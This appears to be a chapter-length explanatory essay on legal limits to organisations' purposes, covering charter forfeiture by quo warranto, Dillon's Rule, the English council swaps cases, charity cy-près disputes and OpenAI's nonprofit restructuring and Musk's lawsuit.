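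Other states could then attack only the parts of a corporate group within their jurisdiction. In 1909 the Missouri Supreme Court awarded a writ of ouster in *The State ex inf. Hadley v. Standard Oil Co*, a case against three oil companies. Missouri's lawyers had argued that the New Jersey company's shares in the three helped prove that they were conspiring, but a Missouri judge could not cancel a New Jersey charter. In 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court broke up the group under federal antitrust law by making the parent distribute its subsidiaries' shares to its own shareholders, so at first the same people owned the separate companies.

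| | North River Sugar | Standard Oil of Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Dissolution (1890) | Removal from the trust (1892) |
| Reorganisation | New Jersey company, 1891 | New Jersey holding company, 1899 |
| First major federal antitrust ruling | Government lost, 1895 | Government won, 1911 |

The two businesses ended up in much the same position, although only one of the companies lost its charter. Whether a court could reach the whole group mattered more than whether one company kept its charter.

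### Why the remedy faded for large companies

Apart from reincorporation, forfeiture had the problem that reducing the harm to innocent people also reduced the punishment of the owners. Suppose three executives of a brewing company bribe officials for years, and the state dissolves the company. It is worth $1 billion as a working business but only $600 million if a receiver sells the breweries and equipment separately. Selling them separately destroys $400 million in value and puts brewers who had no part in the bribery out of work. If the receiver instead sells the company whole for $1 billion, most of the staff keep their jobs, but the shareholders get nearly the full value of their investment, and some of them may be the buyers.

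Regulators and prosecutors also gained remedies better suited to particular offences. A fine takes money without closing a factory, and an injunction can stop an illegal price or a merger. Young adds that shareholders now have many ways to hold managers to account. Even when Texas used the attorney general's constitutional power over corporations to sue Southwestern Bell in the 1970s over allegedly extortionate telephone rates, it sought an injunction rather than the company's dissolution.

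Forfeiture survived as a punishment, but it is easily confused with the much more common practice of state officials dissolving companies that have not paid an annual fee or filed a report. Officials usually do this without a trial, and the owners can often revive the company by paying what they owe. A total for all dissolved companies would therefore mostly count businesses that were abandoned or whose owners forgot the paperwork.

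Reported cases give some idea of the punitive kind. To show that crimes could justify quo warranto, Young cites decisions from Nebraska, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio between 1889 and 1900, and one from Illinois in 1951. He chose them to support a point of law, so they do not show how many such cases there were. In some of them, the state asked for less than dissolution. He notes that before 2025 his court had not discussed the nature of quo warranto for more than a century.

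### New York and the National Rifle Association

Recent attempts to dissolve well-known organisations have mostly targeted nonprofits. In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group chartered in the state in 1871. She accused its leaders of diverting millions of dollars to themselves and their associates. James, a Democrat, had called the NRA a terrorist organisation while running for office.

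In January 2021 the NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas and announced that it would reincorporate there. A federal judge dismissed the bankruptcy in May, finding that the NRA had filed it to gain an advantage over James. Moving to a friendlier state had worked well for the trusts, but the NRA's attempt failed because it needed a court's help to move.

In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen dismissed James's request for dissolution but let much of her case continue. His reasoning was close to Finch's. He found that the alleged misspending had mainly hurt the NRA and its members, that James had not alleged the kind of public harm that would justify dissolution, and that narrower remedies were available. In 2024 a jury found the NRA's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, liable for $5.4 million, and Cohen later barred him from its leadership for ten years. These remedies held LaPierre responsible without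 taking the organisation away from its members.

### The Texas suits

On 7 February 2024, officials working for the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, went to a shelter run by Annunciation House in El Paso and demanded its records. The Catholic charity had housed migrants and homeless people for decades. It asked for thirty days to respond, but Paxton's office gave it one day. The charity sued, and Paxton asked for permission to seek to revoke its charter, accusing it of illegally harbouring migrants. The charity denied this and said federal immigration officials regularly sent people to it.

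A trial judge blocked Paxton's case that July, but the Texas Supreme Court reversed the decision on 30 May 2025. The vote was 8–0, according to Moore and Ramirez (2025). Young's opinion held that the attorney general could file the case and that criminal acts could be a ground for it. The court did not decide whether Annunciation House had committed any. Young wrote that judges should normally give the attorney general permission to file, and that only an express statute could take away the power to do so.

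On 9 November 2026, six days after Paxton lost an election for the U.S. Senate, his office dropped the case before it reached trial. It also dropped a suit to close FIEL, a Houston immigrant group whose political activities and posts it had challenged. La Nación's *Ken Paxton se retira de batalla para cerrar dos organizaciones de ayuda* reports that Texas cannot bring the same claims against either group again. In return, Annunciation House gave up its own claims and agreed not to ask for its legal fees.

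A week later Paxton dropped a suit to stop the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, from operating in Texas. He dropped it without prejudice, which means it could be refiled, according to KERA News' *Outgoing Texas AG Ken Paxton dismisses lawsuit against CAIR* (2026).

Paxton's office gave no reason for dropping the two migrant cases. Ruben Garcia, who runs Annunciation House, credits the election, in which Democrats also won the attorney general's office. The timing fits, but nobody has shown that the election caused the decision. The incoming attorney general, Nathan Johnson, has said he will not continue Paxton's suits, according to Delaware Public Media's *Texas drops suit against Delaware reproductive care provider* (2026).

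### A last resort, or a political weapon?

Pollman, in *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*, calls quo warranto "an imperfect remedy but a powerful last resort". Paxton's lawyer Ryan Baasch defended it on similar grounds before the Texas Supreme Court. He argued that an injunction would deter no one because it would only tell Annunciation House not to break the law again. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Supreme Court gives initial win to Paxton in migrant shelter case* (2025) reports that Paxton's office wanted the closure to send a message to similar organisations.

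This argument is convincing for an organisation that exists to commit crimes, such as a sham charity that treats each fine as a business expense. It is weaker where prosecutors could charge the people responsible, because the threat of prison also deters crime. It also holds only if the organisation is guilty, which Texas never proved against Annunciation House.

Politicians have used the power against their opponents for centuries. In 1683 Charles II's lawyers used quo warranto to take away the City of London's charter, which gave the king control over a city that had resisted him. Parliament reversed the judgment after the revolution of 1688. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica identified more than twelve cases in which Paxton's office used consumer protection laws to investigate groups whose work conflicted with his views or those of his supporters. Most of these cases were not attempts to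 revoke a charter, but they suggest how he chose his targets. James, a Democrat, raised the same suspicion with her campaign remarks, although Cohen rejected the NRA's claim that she had sued in retaliation for its views.

Judges are the main protection against this, because an attorney general can ask for dissolution but cannot order it. In New York, Cohen threw out the request before trial. In Texas, that protection came only after Annunciation House had spent 33 months in litigation. In an interview quoted in Off the Kuff's *The wins keep on coming*, Garcia described such suits as a "wet blanket" over the work of other groups, including ones that Paxton never sued.

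A state could keep the power to revoke charters and still reduce this danger by requiring evidence of serious public harm before the attorney general can file. In Texas, the 2025 ruling still prevents judges from adding that requirement, but the legislature could add it. Garcia has asked legislators to find a way to prevent such cases.

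## Why do purpose limits still bind public bodies?

An English council can sometimes escape a contract just because the contract falls outside the council's purposes, although an ordinary company in England or the United States no longer can. Legislatures create local authorities by statute and give them particular powers, as they once did for canal companies. An English court generally treats a council's contract outside those powers as void, even if both sides have performed it for years.

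### Dillon's Rule

American courts developed their strictest version of this limit after towns borrowed heavily to attract railways. In September 1853 voters in Wapello County, Iowa, voted 1,067 to 208 to buy $100,000 of railway shares, according to *State ex rel. Burlington & Missouri River Railroad v. County of Wapello*. The county would pay with twenty-year bonds at up to 8 per cent, so its taxpayers could owe $8,000 a year in interest even if the railway never paid a dividend. Other Iowa towns and counties made similar deals, and several stopped paying their bondholders after the panic of 1857.

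In 1862 Iowa's supreme court held that counties had no power to buy railway shares. Investors who had bought local bonds in good faith turned to the federal courts. One of them, Rogers, sued for unpaid interest on bonds that the city of Burlington had issued to lend $75,000 to the railway in the 1862 case. The city argued that nothing showed it had authority to issue the bonds. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Rogers because the city's charter let it borrow for public purposes.

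In *City of Clinton v. Cedar Rapids & Missouri River R.R.* (1868), a city wanted to keep a railway out of its streets and argued in part that the company's own articles did not authorise the line. The Supreme Court of Iowa ruled against the city. Chief Justice John Dillon held that a city owes its existence and all its powers to the legislature, which could let a railway use the streets without the city's consent.

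In another case that year he wrote that a city has only the powers the legislature grants in express words, those necessarily implied in the express ones, and those essential to its declared purposes. Powers of the last kind had to be "not simply convenient, but indispensable". If there is a fair doubt about whether a power exists, the court must decide against the city. This became known as Dillon's Rule.

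A town with an express power to run a fire brigade can also buy a fire engine and hire a mechanic to maintain it. The town may not open a garage to repair private cars in the mechanic's spare time, even if that would be convenient and might save taxpayers money, because the brigade can run without one. A railway company that wanted to run a similar sideline would have had a better chance, because courts were more generous about companies' implied powers.

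Dillon put the rule in a treatise on municipal law in 1872. A panic the following year led many more towns to default on railway bonds, and courts across the country adopted his rule. But the rule could not have prevented many of these debts, because legislatures had often expressly authorised them. Dillon had tried to deal with that problem in *Hanson v. Vernon* (1869), where he rejected an act that let townships tax residents to help railways, but Iowa's court upheld a similar act the next year. After the defaults, many states limited local borrowing more directly by adopting constitutional ceilings on local debt.

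The main opposition to Dillon's Rule came from supporters of home rule, under which a city can generally act unless state law forbids it. In 1871 Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge, argued that local self-government was a right legislatures could not take away. Few courts agreed, but states could put home rule in their constitutions, and Missouri did so for St Louis in 1875. Iowa kept the strict approach for much longer. In *Logan & Sons v. Pyne* (1876) its supreme court repeated that doubts about a city's powers count against the city.

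A 2003 Brookings Institution study found that 39 states still applied Dillon's Rule, 31 of them to all municipalities and eight to only some. Many of these states also have some form of home rule. In Illinois, for example, a municipality with more than 25,000 people gets home rule automatically, while a smaller one remains under Dillon's Rule unless its voters adopt home rule. Even in a home-rule city, a state statute usually overrides a conflicting local law.

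### A bet on interest rates

The best-known English case on council powers concerned interest-rate swaps, in which two parties exchange interest payments on an imaginary loan. For example, a council and a bank might agree that, on an imaginary loan of £1 million, the bank owes the council 10 per cent a year and the council owes the bank the market rate. Each year, whoever owes more pays the difference.

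| Market rate that year | Payment under the swap | Total interest if the council also has a £1 million loan at 10% | Result if it has no loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Bank pays £20,000 | £80,000 | Gains £20,000 |
| 10% | None | £100,000 | No gain or loss |
| 13% | Council pays £30,000 | £130,000 | Loses £30,000 |

A council that had the loan could use the swap to turn its fixed rate into a variable one. The Bank of England's *Local authority swaps* (1991), written as evidence for a parliamentary committee, explains why a council might want this. Councils could borrow at low fixed rates from a government lender, and their income tended to move with inflation, as interest rates did. A council with a variable-rate loan could swap in the other direction and fix its cost at £100,000. A council without a matching loan was only betting on interest rates.

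The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham began making swaps in December 1983. Hill (1990), in *Legal Capacities of Statutory Bodies in Relation to Financial Dealings*, describes how the notional total of its swaps and related contracts grew from £135 million to £3,727.5 million between April 1987 and July 1988. The council's debt in March 1989 was about £390 million, so most of these contracts cannot have matched its loans. The council had taken no legal advice before it began, and the officers who traded lacked suitable training and experience.

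The council would make money on most of the contracts if interest rates fell. Rates rose, and the council stood to lose well over £100 million, or more than £600 for each of its roughly 150,000 residents. It stopped paying in February 1989. That May its auditor, Anthony Hazell, asked a court to declare the transactions unlawful. The council supported him, and the banks joined the case to defend their contracts.

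### Incidental to the incidental

No statute expressly gave councils the power to make swaps, so the case depended on section 111 of the Local Government Act 1972, which let a council do anything that would facilitate its functions or was "conducive or incidental" to them. The first court held that every swap was void. Swaps were neither borrowing nor investing, and the judges thought they were at best "incidental to the incidental".

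The Court of Appeal compared swaps to insurance. An insurance policy is a separate contract from whatever it protects, but a council can justify buying one by pointing to the risk it covers. Similarly, it could justify a swap by pointing to a particular debt. On this view, the trading of 1987 and 1988 was unlawful because nobody had tried to match it to the council's debts, but later contracts made to limit the losses were lawful.

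The judges also considered an argument, based on the *Sutton's Hospital* rule, that the borough had the capacity of a natural person because a royal charter had created it. According to Hill, the Court of Appeal accepted that the corporation had this capacity but held that statutes still limited what the council could do with its funds.

In January 1991 the House of Lords restored the first court's ruling in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991). Lord Templeman began from the principle that a council, although elected, is "not a sovereign body" and can do only what Parliament expressly or impliedly authorises. Parliament had set detailed rules on why and how councils could borrow and how they had to account for repayment. Lord Templeman concluded that an implied power to make swaps was inconsistent with these rules, according to Maitland Chambers' *Hazell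 v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC (1991)*.

The banks' defence of the swaps as "debt management" also failed. Lord Templeman said that the phrase only described a council's prudent handling of its debts and was not itself one of the council's functions. The case summary *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* quotes him as adding that a power is not incidental "merely because it is convenient or desirable or profitable". Section 111 embodied the test from *Great Eastern*, which had let a railway hire out its locomotives. The Lords applied that test as strictly as they had in the case of the Mersey Railway's omnibuses.

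This was harsh on councils that had used swaps carefully, and the Bank of England's evidence describes Hammersmith as very different from most of the other councils involved. The Court of Appeal's test would have protected the careful councils. But under that test a bank would have had to find out whether an officer had matched each swap to a debt, which it could not learn from a statute.

### Unwinding the swaps

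About 130 councils had made swaps with some 80 banks. The Bank of England wrote that nobody had questioned the councils' powers until 1987, and that some banks had asked for and received assurances that the swaps were valid. These assurances made no legal difference. Estimates at the time put the banks' losses at several hundred million pounds.

People who made ordinary loans to councils did not have this problem. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1991), the record of parliamentary debates, lenders did not have to ask whether a council had the power to borrow and were entitled to repayment. This protection did not cover swaps because they were not loans. Several groups proposed legislation to let councils pay under the void swaps, but the government told Parliament in May 1991 that it would not alter the parties' existing obligations (Hansard, 1991).

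The banks could still ask for restitution, the return of money paid under a void contract. A judge counted 42 banks suing 62 councils, according to the encyclopedia article *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham LBC*. In *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. London Borough of Islington*, which the House of Lords decided in 1996, a German bank had paid Islington £2.5 million at the start of a swap. Islington paid back £1,354,474 before it stopped paying, which left £1,145,526 unreturned.

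By the time the case reached the Lords, the dispute was mainly about interest. The judges held that a payment under a void contract does not by itself create a trust, and they refused to award compound interest, as *Simple Interest Only* explains. On £1 million at 10 per cent for five years, simple interest is £500,000 and compound interest is about £610,500, so a council that delayed repayment kept part of the benefit of having the money.

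Kleinwort Benson, another bank, had missed the six-year deadline to sue for some of its payments, but the six years would start later if it had paid by mistake and could not have discovered the mistake sooner. Since 1802, English courts had generally refused to order the return of money paid because of a mistake about the law. Euromoney's *Keep your winnings on deposit* notes that everyone involved had thought the payments were valid when the bank made them.

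According to *Kleinwort Benson Ltd. v. Lincoln City Council et al* (1999), the bank had paid £811,208, recovered £388,114 and sought the remaining £423,094. In 1998 the House of Lords abolished, by three votes to two, the old rule that had barred such claims. A bank could then reclaim payments on swaps that both sides had completed, if it sued soon enough after discovering its mistake.

Restitution did not return everyone to their starting position. Suppose a bank makes the £1 million swap with a council and an opposite swap with a manufacturer, so that gains on one cover losses on the other. The market rate rises to 13 per cent. The bank owes the manufacturer £30,000 but cannot collect the same amount from the council, because only the council's swap is void. Councils could lose too, since one that had gained from a sensible swap might have to repay its gains.

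Even so, most banks eventually recovered the principal they had paid, which Euromoney's *When even judges don't understand the law* calls, in a sense, "a lucky escape". They did not recover their expected profits or all of their legal fees. The litigation reached the House of Lords four times, according to a review of *Lessons of the Swaps Litigation*.

### Protection for contractors

A Court of Appeal ruling in 1996 made lenders more nervous. Allerdale council, in the north of England, had set up a company to build a swimming pool and holiday flats, and had guaranteed its £6 million bank loan. The company failed, and the court held that the guarantee was void because the council had no power to give it. The government was then trying to persuade private firms to build and run public facilities under long contracts, and the firms' banks wanted to know that councils would have to pay.

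Parliament responded with the Local Government (Contracts) Act 1997. If a council certifies that it has the power to make a contract for services or facilities lasting at least five years, the contractor can normally enforce the contract even if the certificate is wrong. The Act also covers certain agreements with the banks financing the work, but it was not designed for standalone swaps.

A court can still review a certified contract in a public-law challenge or a case brought by an auditor. Suppose a council signs a 25-year contract for a school, and a judge rules in the third year that the council had no power to make it. The judge can set the contract aside, but the contractor receives whatever compensation the parties agreed for this situation. If they agreed none, it can claim damages as if the council had broken a valid contract. Residents can therefore still stop an unlawful project,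 although they may have to pay to compensate the contractor.

### What happened when Parliament loosened the limit?

The Localism Act 2011 gave English councils a "general power of competence", which lets them do anything an individual can generally do unless legislation restricts it. Where the new power overlaps with an older one, restrictions on the older power still apply, and a council that acts for a commercial purpose must do so through a company. On 10 February 2012, a judge held that Bideford Town Council had no power to include prayers in its formal meetings. Ministers objected to the ruling and brought the general power into force for larger councils about a week later.

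According to Local Government Lawyer's *Interest rate swaps*, the general power allowed Plymouth City Council to make a swap despite *Hazell*. A council must still act reasonably and manage its money with care, so it cannot necessarily trade as Hammersmith did.

Several councils then lost large sums on investments. Thurrock, east of London, borrowed more than £1 billion, much of it from other councils, and put about £655 million into a group of businesses that owned solar farms. In December 2022 it announced that it could not close that year's budget gap of about £470 million. Woking borrowed heavily to lend to companies redeveloping its town centre, and made a similar announcement in 2023.

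Both failures came after the 2011 Act, but the Act was probably not the main cause. Since 2004, under an Act of 2003, councils had been able to decide how much they could afford to borrow, and to invest for the prudent management of their finances, so Thurrock did not obviously need a wider power to buy bonds. The 2011 Act also fits poorly with the timing of councils' spending on commercial property. The general power was in force throughout the six years to March 2019, but the National Audit Office estimated that councils spent £6.6 billion in the last three of those years, more than fourteen times as much as in the first three.

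Cuts in government grants gave councils a strong reason to look for other income, and low interest rates made borrowing cheap. Government inspectors at Thurrock found that councillors had exercised little control over the officers making the investments. Hammersmith had got into similar trouble under much narrower powers, and more than a hundred English councils had deposits in Icelandic banks that failed in 2008. The 2011 Act may have made councils more willing to think of themselves as businesses, but its effect is hard to separate from the pressure on their budgets.

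The strict rule would not have helped Thurrock much once it had invested, either. Hammersmith owed money to solvent banks, so voiding its contracts saved its residents more than £100 million. Thurrock had already paid out its money, and a void contract would have given it a claim against businesses that could not repay in full. In 2020 the government instead stopped its lending body from lending to councils that planned to buy property mainly for income. This reduced the supply of loans to councils without requiring a judge to decide what a council's purposes are.

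### Venice in the English courts

Italian councils also made swaps, often under contracts governed by English law. English courts apply Italian law to decide what an Italian council had the power to do. If the council had no power to make the contract, English law treats this as a lack of capacity and the contract is void.

In 2002 Venice issued a variable-rate bond and limited its risk through a swap with the American bank Bear Stearns, which put a ceiling and a floor on the rate. With a ceiling of 6 per cent and a floor of 3 per cent, for example, a city would pay 6 per cent when the market rate was 9 and 3 per cent when it was 1. In 2007 Venice extended the bond to 2037, and two other banks, Intesa and Dexia, took over the swap and changed it to match. They paid Bear Stearns about €8.1 million, the value of the old swap to that bank, and the new terms passed this cost on to Venice over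 time. Interest rates collapsed the next year, which made the floor expensive for Venice.

In 2020 Italy's highest civil court ruled, in a case about the town of Cattolica, that councils had lacked the capacity to make speculative swaps and that some swaps amounted to borrowing. The Italian constitution lets councils borrow only to pay for investment. England's High Court relied on that decision in *Banca Intesa Sanpaolo Spa & Anor. v Comune Di Venezia* (2022), holding that Venice's swaps were void because they were speculative and involved unlawful borrowing.

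The Court of Appeal reversed this in *Banca Intesa Sanpaolo S.p.A. & Anr -v- Comune di Venezia* (2023). It treated the original swap as a hedge, meaning a contract that reduces an existing risk. Stephenson Harwood's *Venice swaps decision sunk by Court of Appeal (Banca Intesa v Venezia)* (2024) reports that the court found the new swaps were also hedges and were not unlawful borrowing. This seems right on the facts, since the new swaps matched the bond's amount, interest rate and end date, whereas Hammersmith had not tried to match its trades to its debts.

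The banks won, but only after four years of litigation over contracts that Venice had performed for more than a decade. The judge in the first trial had called the Cattolica decision a radical change from lawyers' previous understanding of Italian law. Macfarlanes' *Local authority had capacity to enter swaps, but "jurisprudential jeopardy" remains* warns that a later court decision can still change whether a council had capacity when it signed.

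The risk has since fallen. In the High Court's *Dexia v Torino* (2026), Mr Justice Andrew Baker noted that two Italian rulings in February 2026 had limited the effect of *Cattolica*, and that English courts had consistently supported the banks. Turin had used its swaps to fix the interest rate on its bonds and paid more than it would have at the variable rate. The judge compared the city to a homeowner who chose a fixed-rate mortgage just before rates fell.

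### Why keep the limit?

An investor who dislikes a company's new business can sell her shares, or diversify beforehand. A resident of Hammersmith could not limit her risk by spreading her local taxes across several boroughs. She could move house, which is expensive, or vote against the councillors at the next election. But a swap remains in force after an election, and Venice's swaps last for thirty years. Councillors who speculate also risk other people's money, much of it from people who have not chosen to invest.

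Limits on councils' powers also help national legislatures control public spending. In the 1980s Parliament let ministers cap the local taxes of some councils. Lord Goff said in *Westdeutsche* that upfront payments like Islington's had attracted these councils because the controls on their finances did not cover them. The bank paid a council immediately and expected to get the money back through later swap payments, much as a lender would. If courts had enforced these contracts, a council could have avoided a limit set by Parliament by finding a bank willing to sign. The company in *Ashbury* had similarly tried to widen its own powers through its articles.

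For a purpose limit to bind, somebody must also be able to enforce it in court. Hammersmith had an independent auditor with a statutory right to sue. In the United States, federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission et al. v. Texas et al* (2025) made it very hard for outsiders to enforce those limits through an ultra vires claim. Texas and a local business objected to a licence for storing nuclear waste, but neither had formally become a party to the licensing process. The Court held by six votes to three that they could not sue. It allows an ultra vires claim only where an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and breaks a specific statutory prohibition, and usually not where Congress has provided another way to challenge the decision. The Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate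 throw in American football. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reports that at least two legal experts think the ruling may also make presidential actions harder to challenge.

A swap worth millions easily justifies the cost of checking a council's powers, unlike the coke supplier's order, but even experts can check and be wrong. In the swaps cases, the banks' own lawyers had accepted for about five years that councils could make swaps. This weakens the usual defence of making outsiders bear the loss, which is that those who sign large contracts with councils are experts. The Bank of England also worried that letting councils escape their contracts would damage London's reputation as a safe place to do business.

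Residents may pay for some of this protection. If builders add 1 per cent to the price of a £50 million project because the contract might be void, the council pays an extra £500,000 even if its powers are clear. The 1997 Act reduces that cost by letting a contractor claim compensation when a court sets a certified contract aside. Compensating a bank that helped Hammersmith bet on interest rates would be harder to justify, because full compensation would make residents pay for the bet after all.

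## Why do purpose limits still bind charities?

English and American law still tie a charity's property to its purposes because that property does not belong to the people who run the charity. The trustees of an animal shelter cannot open a nightclub even if they all agree, because donors gave the shelter its money to help animals, and the government usually added to it through tax relief. If all the shareholders of a bakery company want to open a nightclub, they risk their own money, so few other people have reason to object.

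### Trusts, corporations and the missing owner

In a charitable trust, trustees hold the property and must use it for the purpose stated in the trust's founding document. They usually need permission from a court or regulator to change that purpose. A nonprofit corporation owns its property itself, and its directors or members can often amend its purposes by a vote. It may earn profits but cannot distribute them to the people who control it.

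A charity that amends its purposes may still have to use the money it already has for the old ones. *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977) concerned a California nonprofit that leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The clinics were charitable too, but a state appeals court held that the corporation had to keep running a hospital because it had presented itself to the public as a hospital. Some other states give directors more freedom.

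Donors usually cannot sue if the people running a charity stray from its purpose. In America, typically only the charity's other directors or trustees and the state attorney general can sue (ProMarket, 2024). The people a charity serves, such as the sick of a whole city, are rarely organised enough to go to court, and judges fear that charities would face constant lawsuits if anyone could bring one. The attorney general therefore acts on the public's behalf.

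In England and Wales, the Charity Commission does most of the enforcement of these limits. It is a government regulator that keeps a register of charities, and it can investigate them, freeze their bank accounts and remove their trustees. People with an interest in a charity can also sue, but they generally need permission from the Commission or a court.

English law also still lets a charity escape some contracts. The Companies Act 2006 stopped ordinary companies from relying on their objects to do this, but section 42 makes an exception for companies that are charities. Suppose the animal shelter is a company, and its directors agree to pay £20,000 for a nightclub's sound equipment.

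| What the seller knew | Value of the equipment | Can the seller enforce the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the company was a charity | Any | Yes |
| Knew it was a charity, but thought the equipment was for a fundraising event | £20,000 | Yes |
| Knew it was a charity, but thought the equipment was for a fundraising event | £5,000 | No |
| Knew it was a charity and knew its objects did not allow a nightclub | £20,000 | No |

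The shelter has to prove what the seller knew, which makes the rule much milder than the one in *Ashbury*. It would have protected the coke supplier, who gave full value and had not read his customer's objects. The shelter cannot widen its objects as easily as the bakery could, because a charitable company needs the Charity Commission's consent to change them.

### The Buck Trust

When a charitable purpose fails, a court can replace it with one close to the original. If a trust exists to treat smallpox and smallpox disappears, for example, the court can let the trustees treat another disease. Lawyers call this power cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Under the traditional test, the original purpose must have become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the donor must have wanted to help charity generally as well as to support the specific purpose.

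The best-known American dispute over this test concerned a gift from Beryl Buck that grew too large. Buck died in 1975 and left most of her estate for the needy, and for other charitable purposes, in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. Her main asset was oil company shares worth about $10 million, which brought in more than $250 million when Shell bought the company in 1979. By the mid-1980s the fund was earning about $30 million a year, or roughly $130 for each person in Marin.

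The San Francisco Foundation, which administered the fund, made grants in five counties around the bay. In 1984 it asked a court to let it spend some of the Buck income in the other four. It argued that Mrs Buck could not have foreseen such a fortune, and that the money would do more good in poorer places. Marin County and the state's attorney general opposed the request.

The court refused in 1986, after a months-long trial. Marin still had needy people and many other charitable uses for the money, so the purpose was not impracticable. The judge held that a court could not move a gift just because it would be more useful elsewhere. The foundation gave up the fund, and a new Marin Community Foundation took it over. Part of the income went to a few large projects based in Marin whose work could benefit people anywhere, such as an institute for research on ageing.

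The argument from usefulness had no obvious limit, since almost any charity in a rich town could do more good in a poor one. The foundation's better argument was that someone who leaves $10 million to her county has not clearly decided what should happen to $300 million. But her will named only Marin, so the court would have had to guess what she wanted done with the larger sum.

Later law has loosened the test. The Uniform Trust Code of 2000, which most American states have adopted, also lets a court act when a purpose has become "wasteful", and it presumes that the donor had a general charitable intent. A model law of 2006 lets institutions change the purpose of small, old funds after notifying the attorney general, without going to court. Since 1960, English law has allowed a change when the original purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the property, in light of the spirit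 of the gift. The San Francisco Foundation would have had a better case under the English test. The Uniform Trust Code might not have helped it, because the judge found that Marin could use the money well.

### When a charity becomes a business

Some charities want to become businesses, usually to raise capital by selling shares. Suppose a nonprofit insurer has $100 million of net assets in its accounts, but investors would pay $1 billion for the business. If its managers can buy it for $100 million, they gain $900 million at charity's expense. Regulators therefore look for an independent valuation and normally require the full value to go to a charity with a similar purpose. They may also restrict what managers can receive.

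The largest conversions of the 1990s were those of Blue Cross health insurers. They had begun as nonprofits around 1930, and in 1994 their national association allowed them to operate for profit. Blue Cross of California had already moved most of its business into a new company, WellPoint, in 1993 and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. It argued that this was not a conversion because the nonprofit still owned the rest. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and the state regulator pressed it to pay. When the conversion was completed in 1996, two new health foundations received more than $3 billion in cash and shares. The shares protected the foundations against a low valuation, because they gained if the price rose.

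A 2002 New York law let Empire Blue Cross convert to a for-profit company but sent 95 per cent of the proceeds to the state's own health spending, including pay rises for health workers. Consumer groups sued, and the state's highest court ruled against them in 2005.

### OpenAI's purpose and its for-profit arm

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its stated purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, January 2026). The technology was to benefit the public, the organisation would seek to make it open source, and nobody was to use the organisation for private gain. OpenAI now says its mission is to ensure that artificial general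 intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

By 2017 the founders thought building AGI would cost more than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The nonprofit then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

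OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. The Markup (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked how OpenAI intended to move assets out of the charity. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control and to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. Both attorneys general accepted the revised plan that October.

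The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) valued the nonprofit's stake in the new corporation at about $130 billion and Microsoft's at about $135 billion. Microsoft owned 27 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), and these valuations imply that the nonprofit owned about 26 per cent. The nonprofit controls the corporation through a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the directors.

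The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the other terms. The corporation must have the same mission as the nonprofit. Its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the corporation's mission or control.

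These terms are stronger than an ordinary purpose clause because a named committee can stop a specific act before it happens. They also leave gaps. The nonprofit's board can give up its special shares. California is entitled to notice of such changes but has no veto under the agreement, so it would have to sue to stop one. Neither state's terms require OpenAI to make its technology open source.

### A donor sues

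Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI and two other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust.

OpenAI replied that a donor had no right to bring the claim. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, relying partly on a 2005 California case in which a court let a donor sue a university for allegedly failing to appoint anyone qualified to a professorship in heart and chest surgery that he had funded. Gonzalez Rogers held that someone who gives money for a specific charitable purpose can sue to enforce that purpose. A gift for an organisation's general purposes does not create a trust that the donor can enforce. Musk said he had given on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and open source, while OpenAI's lawyers said his gifts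 were unconditional. The judge left this question for trial.

Both sides had documents that helped their case. In November 2017, days after the founders had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote privately that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". But Altman sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019.

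Those emails mattered because Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust. His claim was too late if he knew or should have known of the breach before 5 August 2021 (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The judge agreed. Musk had wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

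The delay saved the defendant from the main penalty, as it had in Ohio's case against Standard Oil, but the jury, unlike the Ohio judges, did not decide whether the company had done anything wrong. Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case, describes filings up to August 2026. By then Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once, but the judge had not granted one. His competition claims were continuing, and the court had appointed a mediator.

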